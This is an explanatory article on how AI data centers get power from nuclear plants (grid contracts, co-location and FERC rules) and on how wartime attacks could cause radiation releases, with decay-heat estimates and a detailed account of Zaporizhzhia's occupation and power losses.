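# Nuclear power plants that supply AI data centers as targets in war

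## How do AI data centers draw power from nuclear plants?

AI data centers are large buildings full of chips that companies use to train and run AI models. One big campus can use as much electricity as a city, day and night. Since 2024, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta have all signed long-term contracts for power from nuclear plants, which run around the clock and emit almost no carbon dioxide. Both kinds of site have been attacked in war. Russian forces seized nuclear plants in Ukraine in 2022, and drones struck data centers in Russia in 2026.

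On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, is building in Balakovo, a city on the Volga that also has one of the country's largest nuclear plants. Sberbank confirmed the attack, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Because data centers near nuclear plants can be attacked, it matters in practice how a data center is connected to a reactor and how far apart the two are.

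### The parts of a nuclear plant

In a nuclear reactor, uranium atoms split inside a steel vessel and heat water, producing steam that turns a turbine and generator to make electricity. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat as the fragments of the split atoms decay. This decay heat is roughly 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output at shutdown and about half a percent a day later. In a reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity from about 3,000 MW of heat, half a percent is still about 15 MW. Pumps therefore have to keep water moving past the fuel long after the plant stops generating electricity.

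The reactor sits inside the containment, a sealed building of thick reinforced concrete designed to hold in radioactive material if the fuel fails. Every year or two, operators replace part of the fuel and move the used part to the spent fuel pool, a deep basin of water that cools it and shields workers from its radiation. Fuel usually stays there for several years before it is cool enough for dry storage in steel and concrete casks.

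The switchyard is an outdoor field of breakers, transformers and steel towers that connects the plant to the grid's high-voltage lines. The plant sends its output through the switchyard and also draws electricity from the grid to run its own cooling and safety systems, especially when the reactor is shut down. Engineers call this incoming supply off-site power. If it fails, emergency diesel generators on the site start automatically and run the safety systems. A plant that loses both off-site power and its emergency generators is in a station blackout.

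A data center next to a nuclear plant connects to the plant's electrical system at one point, either the switchyard or the wiring just behind it. The data center is not part of the reactor's cooling or safety equipment.

### Four arrangements

Most deals between technology companies and nuclear plants are contracts to buy power over the grid. The company agrees to pay the plant's owner for a set number of megawatts, often for about 20 years. The plant feeds the public grid as before, and the data center draws from that grid. Electricity from every power station on a grid mixes, so nobody can trace a given server's power to a given reactor. The owner gets money that may pay for an upgrade or keep an old reactor open, and the company often gets the right to claim a carbon-free supply. The grid is the only link between the two sites, which can be hundreds of kilometers apart.

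A data center can also be built near the plant and connect at the plant's switchyard or at a substation that the local utility builds close by. Because the electricity passes through the grid's meter first, the customer pays to use the grid and can draw on other power stations while the reactor is down for refueling. The two sites share the switchyard or the lines that leave it, and are typically no more than a few kilometers apart.

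In behind-the-meter supply, a line runs from the plant's side of the meter straight to the data center, bypassing the public grid. The data center shares some of the plant's electrical equipment and often sits on land that used to belong to the plant. Cables for hundreds of megawatts are expensive, so the data center is built close to the plant. But US rules require the owner to control the land immediately around a reactor, which in practice leaves a gap of several hundred meters or more.

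"Co-location" has two meanings. In the ordinary sense, a data center is co-located if it stands next to the plant that supplies it, whichever side of the meter its cable starts from. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission of power between US states, uses a narrower definition. Its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) defines a co-located customer as one "physically connected to the facilities" of a power plant on the plant's side of the point where it meets the grid. FERC has good reason to define the term by wiring, which determines who pays for what. The ordinary sense is more useful for discussing war, because the wiring doesn't affect how far the data center is from the reactor.

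Several companies also want to build new small reactors for particular data center campuses. The reactor and campus would share a site and a private power network, perhaps with only a modest link to the public grid. The buildings could stand closer together than at a large plant. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, adopted a rule that lets owners of small reactors base the size of their emergency planning zone on the reactor's risk, while large plants must plan for a zone of about ten miles. Aalo Atomics, a start-up, broke ground in August 2025 on a 10 MW reactor at the Energy Department's laboratory site in Idaho and plans a data center beside it. A presidential order in May 2025 had opened the way for the department to designate AI data centers at its sites as defense facilities. Most other plans are at an earlier stage, and some are essentially contracts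 to buy power. Google's 2024 agreement with the developer Kairos Power, for up to 500 MW by 2035, begins with a reactor in Tennessee that will sell into the regional grid.

### Contracts that share only the grid

The best-known nuclear deal for AI will deliver power through the grid. In September 2024, Constellation Energy, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, announced that it would restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and rename it the Crane Clean Energy Center. Constellation had closed the reactor in 2019 because it was unprofitable. The reactor beside it partly melted down in 1979. Microsoft agreed to buy the output, about 835 MW, for 20 years. Constellation first planned the restart for 2028 and later moved it up to 2027. The power will go into the grid of PJM, which operates the high-voltage network in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois,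 and Microsoft will count it against the electricity its data centers in the region use.

Meta's June 2025 contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois works the same way. It covers 1,121 MW for 20 years from June 2027, when a state subsidy that has kept the plant open runs out, and it supports a 30 MW upgrade. Clinton already feeds the grid, so the upgrade is the only physical change.

In the fall of 2026, Constellation signed two more contracts, both for 20 years (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). The contract with Amazon will add 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland (Constellation, 2026). The contract with Google will add 890 MW across 11 reactors (Patel, 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*) through uprates, which are increases in the power that existing reactors may produce. Google is in effect buying an average of about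 80 MW from each reactor, and no data center could be next to all 11.

These four contracts together cover about 3,000 MW, and none of them requires a company to build anything near a reactor. Contracts like these will likely remain the pattern for some time. In August 2026, Constellation's chief executive called existing power plants the "bedrock" of data center supply (Howland, 2026, *Existing power plants are 'bedrock' in supplying data centers*), and most existing plants already have a grid connection that can carry their full output.

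Public plans also call for Abu Dhabi's AI campus to use nuclear power. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, which is to reach 5,000 MW, with American partners. When the partners announced it in May 2025, they named nuclear, solar and gas as its power sources. Any nuclear share has to come from Barakah, the only nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, which has four reactors and a capacity of about 5,600 MW. Barakah stands on the coast some 200 km or more west of the city of Abu Dhabi, and the campus would receive its share over the national grid.

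### Data centers beside a reactor

Susquehanna, a 2,500 MW plant in Pennsylvania, is the main American case of co-location. Its majority owner, Talen Energy, developed a data center campus next door and sold it to Amazon Web Services in 2024. World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership* gives the campus a planned size of 960 MW and describes a direct connection to the plant. The connection was behind the meter, and the grid agreement allowed it to carry 300 MW. Talen wanted to raise this to 480 MW, but in November 2024 the federal energy regulator, FERC, rejected the amended agreement because a majority of commissioners found that the grid operator, PJM, had not justified its special terms.

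Talen and Amazon then enlarged the deal and changed how the power is delivered. In June 2025 they signed a 17-year, $18 billion contract for up to 1,920 MW, about three quarters of the plant's capacity, according to POWER Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. The plant sends this power to the PJM grid, Talen sells it to Amazon as a retail supplier, and the local utility delivers it. Talen planned to move the original 300 MW to the grid side of the meter in spring 2026, to coincide with a refueling outage, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Talen Energy Expands Nuclear Energy Relationship with Amazon*. Talen believed the new arrangement did not need FERC approval, Utility Dive reported at the time. The contract is still in force, and in November 2026 Talen counted it toward its income through 2036 in *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026).

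The 1,920 MW figure overstates how much compute sits near the Susquehanna reactors, because Amazon can use the power at data centers across Pennsylvania, and a 960 MW campus could take no more than half of it. The switch to grid supply made Susquehanna contractually similar to Clinton, but Amazon's buildings are as close to the reactors as they were before.

Russia has an older example. In the late 2010s, Rosenergoatom, the state company that runs the country's nuclear plants, opened a data center at Udomlya, near its four-reactor Kalinin plant northwest of Moscow. The company advertises the site's power supply from the plant. The data center is operating and has a design capacity of about 48 MW, which is small compared with Susquehanna. It was built for general hosting and cloud services before the present demand for AI chips.

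It is less clear how Sberbank's data center in Balakovo would get its power. Sberbank signed the 2020 memorandum on the project with the regional government and Rosseti, which runs Russia's power lines, and The Insider does not list the nuclear plant's operator among the parties. This suggests that the power would come over the public grid, which the Balakovo plant feeds. The data center was unfinished when the drones hit it, with completion due in early 2027, so it had yet to draw its full supply.

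### The American rules on co-location

FERC's decisions will strongly affect how many more data centers are built beside American reactors. The attraction of co-location is speed. A large new customer may wait years while the grid operator plans and builds line upgrades, and the queues have grown so long that even power sellers complain. The chief executive of Vistra, which owns nuclear plants in Texas and elsewhere, said in August 2026 that he would like to see the queues "culled" (DiGangi, 2026, *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say*). A data center that takes most of its power from the plant next door needs less from the grid, so developers argue that it should wait less and pay less.

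Utilities answer that such a data center still relies on the grid, and FERC has largely agreed. It opened an inquiry into PJM's rules in February 2025 and that December, in its *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025), found them unjust and unreasonable, the legal standard for rejecting a grid operator's terms. The rules did not make clear what a generator had to do to serve a customer on its own side of the meter, and the companies that own PJM's lines each handled this differently. A co-located customer might also benefit for free from two services that all grid customers pay for: regulation, the constant small adjustments that keep supply and demand equal, and black start, the ability to restart the grid after a collapse. Households could then have to cover that customer's share of the cost.

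FERC also found fault with the older practice of letting customers subtract behind-the-meter generation from their demand when PJM calculates their grid charges. PJM still had to serve those customers in full if their own generator stopped, but was not planning for their full demand. FERC told PJM to limit the practice to customers below a size threshold, with a three-year transition and exemptions for some existing contracts.

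In return, co-located customers got more choice in how they buy grid service. They can take ordinary network service for their whole demand, with an interruptible version until new lines are built. They can also buy a fixed amount of firm grid power, or an amount that PJM may cut when the system is short. The law firm Foley & Lardner explained in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* that a data center with most of its supply on site could contract for a smaller amount of firm service and avoid expensive upgrades.

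FERC's order also helps new plants. JD Supra's *FERC's PJM Co-Location Order* describes an example from FERC in which a 1,000 MW generator with a 900 MW data center beside it may ask for the right to send only the remaining 100 MW to the grid. PJM then studies the project at that smaller size. This is probably the most valuable part of the ruling for anyone who wants to build a reactor and a data center together. A conventional reactor would still need its grid connection for off-site power, however little power it sells through it.

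Settling the details has taken most of 2026. In April, FERC (2026) accepted some parts of PJM's first set of revisions, which covered the faster routes for new generators, and rejected others. On June 18, it upheld its main findings against requests to reconsider and accepted only some of PJM's second set. It also set many of the terms for the new services and gave PJM and the line owners 60 days to file corrected rules. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026) read the June order as a signal of what FERC will expect from grid operators elsewhere.

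A parallel dispute concerns large customers in general, whether or not they are co-located with a power plant. PJM had proposed to cut off big new users in a shortage if they had not brought matching new generation with them. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026 on the grounds that it intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). According to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026), the major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16, and PJM's would study requests from large customers and generators together in a single one-year review. If FERC approves it and the review takes only a year as planned, developers would be able to get ordinary grid supply sooner and would have one less reason to build next to a reactor.

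## How can a military attack make a nuclear plant release radiation?

An attack can release radiation directly by breaking open a structure that holds nuclear fuel. It can also do so indirectly by cutting off the electricity or water that keeps the fuel cool, so that the fuel overheats and damages the barriers around it. Nearly all the radioactive material at a plant is in the reactors, spent fuel pools and dry storage casks, so damage to an office building or turbine hall usually releases little or nothing by itself. The danger from a loss of cooling depends mainly on the amount of decay heat, which determines how long operators have to restore cooling.

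### How much heat the fuel gives off after shutdown

When the control rods stop a reactor, its fuel contains hundreds of kinds of radioactive atoms that give off heat as they decay. Some decay within seconds and others take decades, so the heat drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Gupta and Forget (2026) found in *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* that a computer model that tracked only 228 kinds of atoms badly underestimated the heat, and that it would need hundreds more to come close to the results of a model that tracked over 3,800.

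For rough estimates, engineers use a short formula:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat and P₀ is the reactor's heat output before shutdown. The time since shutdown is t, and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The first term falls by 37 percent each time t grows tenfold. The second term corrects for the slow-decaying atoms that a reactor builds up only over years of running. The formula is usually named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* reports not finding it in the papers that a standard reference cites for it.

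A reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat and has run for a year has a T of about 31.5 million seconds. One day after shutdown, t is 86,400 seconds, so the first term is 0.1030 and the second is 0.0316. The difference, 0.0714, times 0.0622 gives 0.0044. The reactor is still producing 0.44 percent of its full heat, or about 13 MW.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full heat output | Decay heat | Water it can boil away in a day |
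|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 1,150 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 500 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW | 270 tonnes |
| 1 month | 0.13% | 4 MW | 150 tonnes |

The last column is calculated from the heat needed to turn water already at boiling point into steam, about 2.26 megajoules per kilogram. In a day, 13 MW adds up to about 1.1 million megajoules, enough to boil away 500 tonnes of water, or a fifth of an Olympic swimming pool. A fire engine could pump that much in a few hours, but it is hard to get water into a reactor that may be under high pressure, and to keep doing so for weeks without a long break.

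These figures are approximate. Some calculations omit the formula's second term. *Tidal energy and Thermal Runaway* (Pulgam, Sudhir and Kataria, 2025) does this and gets 8.84 MW for Fukushima's Unit 1 a day after shutdown. The full formula gives about 6 MW for that reactor if it had run for a year before shutdown. Argonne's researchers consider formulas of this kind useful for the first few days and too high after that, though generally within a factor of two of measured heat, so the 4 MW figure for one month is probably an overestimate.

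### The indirect path, from lost power to melted fuel

The path to a release usually starts with the loss of off-site power. Damage to the plant's switchyard or power lines can cause this, as can a grid collapse hundreds of kilometers away. An attack on a country's power system can thus endanger a plant that wasn't a target, and so might an attack on a data center that shares the plant's switchyard. If the reactor is running, it normally shuts down within seconds.

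The emergency diesel generators then start, usually in well under a minute. A plant has several, so one can fail without stopping the cooling. Darya Dolzikova and Jack Watling interviewed plant staff and officials in Ukraine for *Dangerous Targets* (2023), a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute. They found that the generators had worked every time a Ukrainian plant lost off-site power, including six times at Zaporizhzhia, but called repeated reliance on them "a very dangerous game to play."

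Generators need fuel, and a plant stores only a limited amount. Estimates of how long Zaporizhzhia's supply would last in the winter of 2022–23 ranged from about 10 to 15 days. In peacetime, trucks can refill the tanks well before they run low, but in a war, fighting may close the roads, and the whole country may be short of diesel. Generators can also break down, and the longer they run, the more maintenance and spare parts they need.

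If the generators stop before off-site power returns, the plant is in a station blackout. Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, acknowledges that plants also have batteries and pumps driven by steam from the reactor. Bennett, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, therefore goes too far in saying that nothing backs up the generators. But the batteries usually last only hours, and the steam-driven pumps need them for instruments and controls. In BYU's *Nuclear Safety* lecture notes, a station blackout is a "beyond design basis" accident, meaning one more severe than the plant's safety systems must be able to handle. US rules nevertheless require each plant to withstand one for a set time, typically four to eight hours. Since Fukushima, many plants have added portable pumps and generators, which can extend that time if crews can reach the reactor and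 connect them.

Without cooling, the water around the fuel boils away. A large reactor's cooling circuit holds a few hundred tonnes of water, so on the first day the top of the fuel may be exposed within hours. The exposed fuel rods heat up quickly. At about 1,200°C, their zirconium tubes react rapidly with steam, producing hydrogen, which can explode, and more heat. The uranium fuel melts at about 2,850°C. Cesium escapes from the fuel much more easily than uranium because it boils at 678°C, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

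Melted fuel does not always cause a large release. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment held and very little radioactive material escaped. But a containment can fail later if steam and hydrogen build up inside it and operators cannot cool it fast enough. Operators may also vent some of the gas to protect the building, which releases some radioactive material.

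Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, went through the whole sequence in March 2011. An earthquake cut off-site power, and the three running reactors shut down as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded most of the emergency diesel generators and much of the plant's other electrical equipment. According to *Decay heat in Fukushima reactors* (Wright, 2011), the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), believed that the fuel in Unit 1 melted within a day of the earthquake. Steam-driven pumps cooled Unit 3 for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for nearly three days, but the fuel in both melted too. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several of the outer buildings, and grid power did not begin to return for about nine days.

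An attack could cause the same failures without an earthquake or a flood. Recovery could also be harder, because repair crews may have to work under fire and a second strike can undo their repairs. But operators often have some warning in a war, and if they shut a reactor down early, its decay heat is much lower by the time power fails. RUSI reported that reactors in cold shutdown for months, as most of those at Zaporizhzhia had been, could be expected to stay safe for several days without power.

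A nuclear plant needs water and capable staff as well as power. Pumps can't cool the reactor without a river, reservoir or pond to carry the heat away, or cooling towers with enough water to run. In a war, staff may have to make good decisions while tired, afraid or working for an occupying army. Human error accounted for 18.5 percent of abnormal events at Ukrainian plants in 2021, before the full-scale invasion, and for as much as 41 percent in 2017.

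### The direct path, through damage to fuel buildings

The containment is the strongest building at most plants. International standards call for it to survive earthquakes, fires, explosions and an aircraft crash. A strike that damages its outer surface may release nothing, because the steel reactor vessel and the fuel rods are further barriers inside. A large release would require a strike that breaks through all of these barriers, or one that also stops the cooling. RUSI thought stray fire at Ukrainian plants was unlikely to cause a major release. It thought a deliberate strike that caused one was unlikely but "not unimaginable," and did not rule out that Russia might stage a release.

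Spent fuel pools are a greater concern. Many are outside the containment in less robust buildings, although some reactor designs, including the Soviet-designed VVER-1000 used at Zaporizhzhia and Balakovo, have the pool inside. If an attack only stops the cooling pumps, the pool heats up slowly. For example, 500 tonnes of fuel giving off an average of 2 kilowatts per tonne would produce 1 megawatt of heat, enough to boil away about 38 tonnes of water a day from a pool that usually holds well over 1,000 tonnes. Operators would have weeks to add water, or less time if they had just moved fuel from a reactor into the pool.

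A spent fuel pool that loses its water through damage is much more dangerous, because the most recently used fuel could get hot enough for its zirconium tubes to catch fire in air. *The vulnerability of nuclear plants during military conflict*, by Don't Nuke the Climate, a group that opposes nuclear power, warns that such a fire would release a very large amount of radioactivity. That is plausible, because a pool can hold several times as much cesium as a reactor. But no spent fuel pool at a commercial power plant has caught fire, so estimates of how much would escape depend on models and laboratory tests.

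Dry storage carries the least risk of the three. Air flowing past the casks removes the fuel's remaining heat without pumps or electricity. Damage to one cask would expose only the fuel in that cask, and without a fire to carry it upward, the contamination would probably stay close to the site. A former Zaporizhzhia employee told Dolzikova and Watling, who couldn't confirm it, that shrapnel had hit a cask there without doing significant damage.

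A release on Chernobyl's scale would probably need both an opening into a building full of radioactive material and a fire to carry the material into the air. Support systems can fail from much less damage, some of it far from the plant. RUSI therefore concluded that the greatest threat to Ukraine's plants was a failure of power or water supply, or human error, with consequences more like Fukushima than Chernobyl. This was a judgment about the fighting in Ukraine up to early 2023, not a calculated probability, and it is less relevant to an attacker who sets out to break open a reactor. The reasoning still applies to most large plants, because nearly all of them have a strong containment and depend on outside power lines.

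### How much escaped at Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl is a poor model for most reactors because its design was different. On April 26, 1986, during a test, power in Unit 4 surged out of control, and explosions destroyed the reactor and its building. The reactor used graphite, which can burn, to sustain its chain reaction, and it had no full containment. Fires carried radioactive material high into the air for about ten days. Most modern reactors, including Ukraine's, use water instead of graphite, and their chain reaction weakens when they overheat or lose water.

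Radioactive releases are measured in becquerels. One becquerel is one atom decaying per second, and a petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion becquerels. The figures below come from *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires de Tchernobyl*, in which France's nuclear safety authority (ASNR) adapted a table from a 2021 UN report.

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
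|---|---|---|
| Reactors that released material | 1 | 3 |
| Cesium-137 released to the air | about 85 PBq | about 10 PBq |
| Share of the cesium-137 in the reactors | about 30% | about 1.3% |
| Iodine-131 released to the air | about 1,760 PBq | about 120 PBq |
| Strontium-90 released to the air | about 10 PBq | less than 0.01 PBq |
| People evacuated or relocated | about 340,000 | about 118,000 |

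Cesium-137 matters most in the long run because it has a half-life of about 30 years and clings to soil. Fukushima's three reactors together held roughly 770 PBq of it, compared with 280 PBq in Chernobyl's one, if the shares in the table are right. But they released about an eighth as much, mostly because Fukushima's containments held back nearly all the cesium despite leaking, while Chernobyl's core was open to the air.

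UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimates that Fukushima released 6 to 20 PBq. It puts the release at about 20 percent of Chernobyl's, based on the average of published estimates, but it used 10 PBq, or about 12 percent, to calculate people's exposure.

Weather also limited how much land was contaminated in Japan. About 80 percent of the cesium-137 fell on the Pacific, according to UNSCEAR, so only about 2 of the 10 PBq released reached land. Most of the cesium from Chernobyl fell on land across Europe. A plant far from the coast could release the same amount as Fukushima and contaminate several times as much land. Fukushima is therefore a reasonable example of the indirect path, but not a worst case.

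### How fuel age and reactor size change the risk

A reactor's fuel loses heat much faster than it loses cesium. Wright calculated that after two months, decay heat would be about 30 percent of what it was when the fuel melted at Fukushima, falling to 10 percent after a year and 2 percent after five years. Iodine-131, which caused many of the thyroid cancers after Chernobyl, has a half-life of eight days and is almost gone after a few months. But about 89 percent of the cesium-137 remains after five years. Old fuel is therefore much less likely to overheat and gives people more time to respond, but if something spreads its cesium, the land can stay contaminated for decades.

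Decay heat is proportional to a reactor's power, so smaller reactors produce less of it. The American developer NuScale's reactor module makes about 250 MW of heat and 77 MW of electricity. By the formula above, it gives off about 1.1 MW one day after shutdown, enough to boil away 42 tonnes of water per day. NuScale places the module in a large pool meant to absorb this heat without pumps, outside power or action by operators. The 10 MW reactor that Aalo is building in Idaho would give off about 0.13 MW one day after shutdown, assuming that it makes about 30 MW of heat. Designs like these could make a station blackout much less dangerous, although none has been tested in a war.

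The advantage is smaller when a site has many small reactors. Twelve NuScale modules would supply about 920 MW of electricity, close to the planned size of Amazon's campus at Susquehanna, and would produce as much heat as the 3,000 MW reactor in the example. After the same time in operation, they would contain roughly as much cesium. A strike that damaged one module would put only a twelfth of the cesium at risk, but modules that share a building or a pool could be damaged together.

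Some small reactor designs also replace the thick containment with other barriers. Kairos, which has a contract with Google, plans to use fuel made of tiny uranium grains with carbon and silicon carbide coatings that hold in most radioactive material up to about 1,600°C. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed in 2018 that developers could use several such barriers together instead of a conventional containment if they show that these keep radiation within the limits. Coated fuel may well do better than ordinary fuel if cooling fails. Its resistance to a direct strike is less clear, because most published tests have covered heat and radiation, not impact.

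## What happened at Zaporizhzhia and Chernobyl?

Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, is the largest nuclear plant in Europe. It has six VVER-1000 reactors totaling 5,700 MW and stands on the south bank of the Dnipro River, which forms part of the front line. Russia has held it since March 2022. By December 2026, the plant had lost all off-site power 28 times, and none of these outages had caused a radiation release. Chernobyl, north of Kyiv, has had no working reactor since 2000. Russian troops occupied it for five weeks in 2022, and in 2025 a drone broke through the steel arch over the reactor that exploded in 1986.

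### The seizure of Zaporizhzhia and the shelling of 2022

Russian troops fought their way into the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in the early hours of March 4, 2022. No army had attacked and occupied a working nuclear plant before. A projectile hit a training building near one of the reactors and started a fire, which crews put out. According to *Update 11* (2022) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear safety monitor, Ukraine told the agency that regular staff were still running the plant and that no radioactive material had escaped. Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, still owns the plant under Ukrainian law, but Rosatom, its Russian counterpart, now controls it.

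Shells landed on and around the plant that summer while it kept supplying Ukraine's grid. On August 5, shelling damaged electrical equipment, and one of the three running reactors shut down. By then the fighting had cut three of the plant's four main 750-kilovolt (kV) power lines. On August 25, a fire under the fourth disconnected the plant from the national grid for the first time since it opened in 1985. A 330 kV backup line still brought in electricity, so the cooling systems did not need the emergency diesel generators.

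Shelling cut the last main line again on September 3. For several days one reactor ran only to power the plant itself, and on September 11 the operators shut it down. Zaporizhzhia has not supplied the grid since. Shutting down that reactor was probably the most useful safety measure of the war, because decay heat has been falling ever since, so each new power cut has affected cooler fuel. Until April 2024, the operators kept one or two reactors at a time in hot shutdown, with water hot enough to make steam, partly to heat the plant and Enerhodar, the town where most of the staff live. All six reactors are now in cold shutdown, with their water below boiling point.

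### Russian troops and equipment at the plant

By July 2022, Russian forces had moved heavy rocket launchers into the Zaporizhzhia complex, according to press reports. IAEA inspectors first reached the plant on September 1 and found military equipment in turbine halls, which stand beside the reactor buildings. They reported up to 40 military vehicles at the plant. Burning vehicles or ammunition in the halls could damage equipment the plant needs.

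Russian forces also laid mines. After its director general, Rafael Grossi, visited in June 2023, the IAEA reported that it knew of mines outside the perimeter and at some places inside it. The plant's security staff described them as defensive. The agency judged that having explosives on the site broke safety standards but would not significantly affect the plant's main safety functions. In later years its teams continued to report troops and military trucks but generally no heavy weapons, though they could have missed some because Russia did not always let them into every part of the plant.

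Ukraine and its allies accused Russia of using the Zaporizhzhia plant as a shield. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in August 2022 that Russian troops were firing from it at Nikopol and Marhanets, two towns across the reservoir. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said Russia did this because it knew Ukrainians would not shoot back and risk hitting a reactor. Footage from early September showed rocket launchers firing from the area of the plant. Russia said its troops were there to guard the plant and denied keeping heavy weapons at it.

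Ukraine limited its attacks around the plant but did not stop them. In the summer of 2022, Ukrainian officers across the river told reporters that they could not return fire with artillery because the reactors were too close. But on July 19 and 20, Ukrainian drones attacked a Russian rocket launcher and soldiers' tents at the plant, and Ukraine's Defense Ministry said the attack killed three soldiers and wounded twelve. In early September, Ukraine's general staff announced precision strikes around Enerhodar. Ukrainian forces have also tried to recapture the plant, and in one attempt that October they reportedly crossed the river by boat.

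The reactors seem to have affected Ukraine's choice of weapons more than its choice of targets. A small drone can hit a parked launcher with much less risk to a reactor than an artillery barrage. It is hard to know how much of Ukraine's restraint came from the general danger of radiation, because the Zaporizhzhia plant is Ukrainian property, Ukrainians live all around it, and Ukraine wants it back. An attacker with no such stake in a plant might be less careful.

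### The IAEA's permanent mission

Two inspectors stayed at Zaporizhzhia when the rest of the September 2022 mission left, and the IAEA has kept a team there ever since. The mission reported that the occupation had compromised all seven pillars, the agency's list of conditions for nuclear safety and security in war. Many of the failures concerned staff. The plant had 907 guards instead of the usual 1,230 and about 80 firefighters instead of 150, and the firefighters worked 48-hour shifts instead of 24-hour ones. Regular staff had to work alongside Rosatom employees who demanded daily reports, and soldiers kept the regular staff out of some areas they needed to reach for repairs. On September 15, the IAEA's board voted 26 to 2 to call on Russia to leave, with Russia and China against, but Russia stayed.

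In May 2023, Grossi presented five principles for protecting the plant to the UN Security Council:

- Nobody should attack the plant or launch attacks from it.
- Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons or to base troops who could attack from it.
- Nobody should put its off-site power at risk.
- Everyone should protect the equipment that its safety depends on.
- Nobody should do anything that undermines the other four principles.

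No treaty backs the five principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia plant that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, presented to the UN Security Council in May 2023. Drones struck the plant in April 2024, and Grossi told an extraordinary meeting of the IAEA's board that the attacks had "significantly" increased the risk of an accident, according to the agency's *Update 222* (2024).

The inspectors have also been in danger. In December 2024, a drone severely damaged an official IAEA vehicle during a team rotation, and conditions delayed the next rotation, according to the IAEA's *Update 279*. Grossi told member states that the agency's presence at Ukraine's plants was an "invaluable asset." The mission is useful mainly because inspectors monitor fuel deliveries and the state of the generators and publish what they find, which gives two governments that distrust each other third-party figures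 to work with. It can't stop an attack or make either army leave.

### The loss of the Kakhovka reservoir

Zaporizhzhia drew its cooling water from a large reservoir behind the Kakhovka dam, downstream on the Dnipro. On June 6, 2023, an explosion destroyed the dam, and most of the reservoir drained away within days. Russia, which controlled the dam at the time, blames Ukraine, but Ukraine and many independent analysts hold Russia responsible.

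The plant avoided a crisis because the reactors had not run for nine months. At full power, each reactor must shed about 2,000 MW of heat through its cooling water, but in shutdown it needs only a tiny fraction of that water. A separate cooling pond beside the plant still held enough water for months. The operators also dug 11 wells, which supply about 250 cubic meters an hour to the smaller ponds that cool the safety systems. This is enough for six reactors in cold shutdown but far too little to run them, so the plant can't return to full output without a new source of water. If the dam had failed in the summer of 2022, operators would have had to shut down the running reactors and cool much hotter fuel from a shrinking supply.

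### Power cuts in 2025 and 2026

The Zaporizhzhia plant lost all off-site power eight times between October 2022 and December 2023, usually for a day or less. The tenth loss began on September 23, 2025, and lasted a month. Damage cut the last remaining main line, Dniprovska, and the 330 kV backup line, Ferosplavna-1, had been out since May. Generators kept the safety systems running until October 23, when crews repaired Dniprovska under the first local ceasefire the IAEA arranged for this purpose.

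| Outage | Time on generators | Ceasefire for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| September 23 to October 23, 2025 | 30 days | First |
| August 20 to September 7, 2026 | 18 days | Seventh |
| November 25 to December 5, 2026 | nearly 11 days | Ninth |

Power cuts became much more frequent in 2026. The Dniprovska line failed again on March 24, leaving the plant with only its backup line, Ferosplavna-1, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). Any damage to Ferosplavna-1 now causes a complete loss of off-site power. By September 7, the plant had suffered 26 such losses since the war began, 10 of them since June, according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Two more by late November brought the total to 28, so 12 of the 28 losses in almost five years of war happened in six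 months.

The August outage began when fighting on the north side of the river cut the Ferosplavna-1 power line. Military activity had already delayed a diesel delivery planned for May. In late August, IAEA staff watched several dozen tonnes of diesel arrive from two stores near the plant, but Grossi still warned that a station blackout could happen within about ten days, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026). The plant's Russian operators said they had enough fuel but that shelling of the access roads prevented them from restocking.

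By September 7, the generators had little more than a week's fuel left, and the operators were running the cooling pumps only part of the time. Ukrainian technicians finished three days of repairs that day and reconnected the line (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026). The Russian-run management said that all safety systems had worked normally throughout. That is compatible with Grossi's warning, because generators work normally until their fuel runs out.

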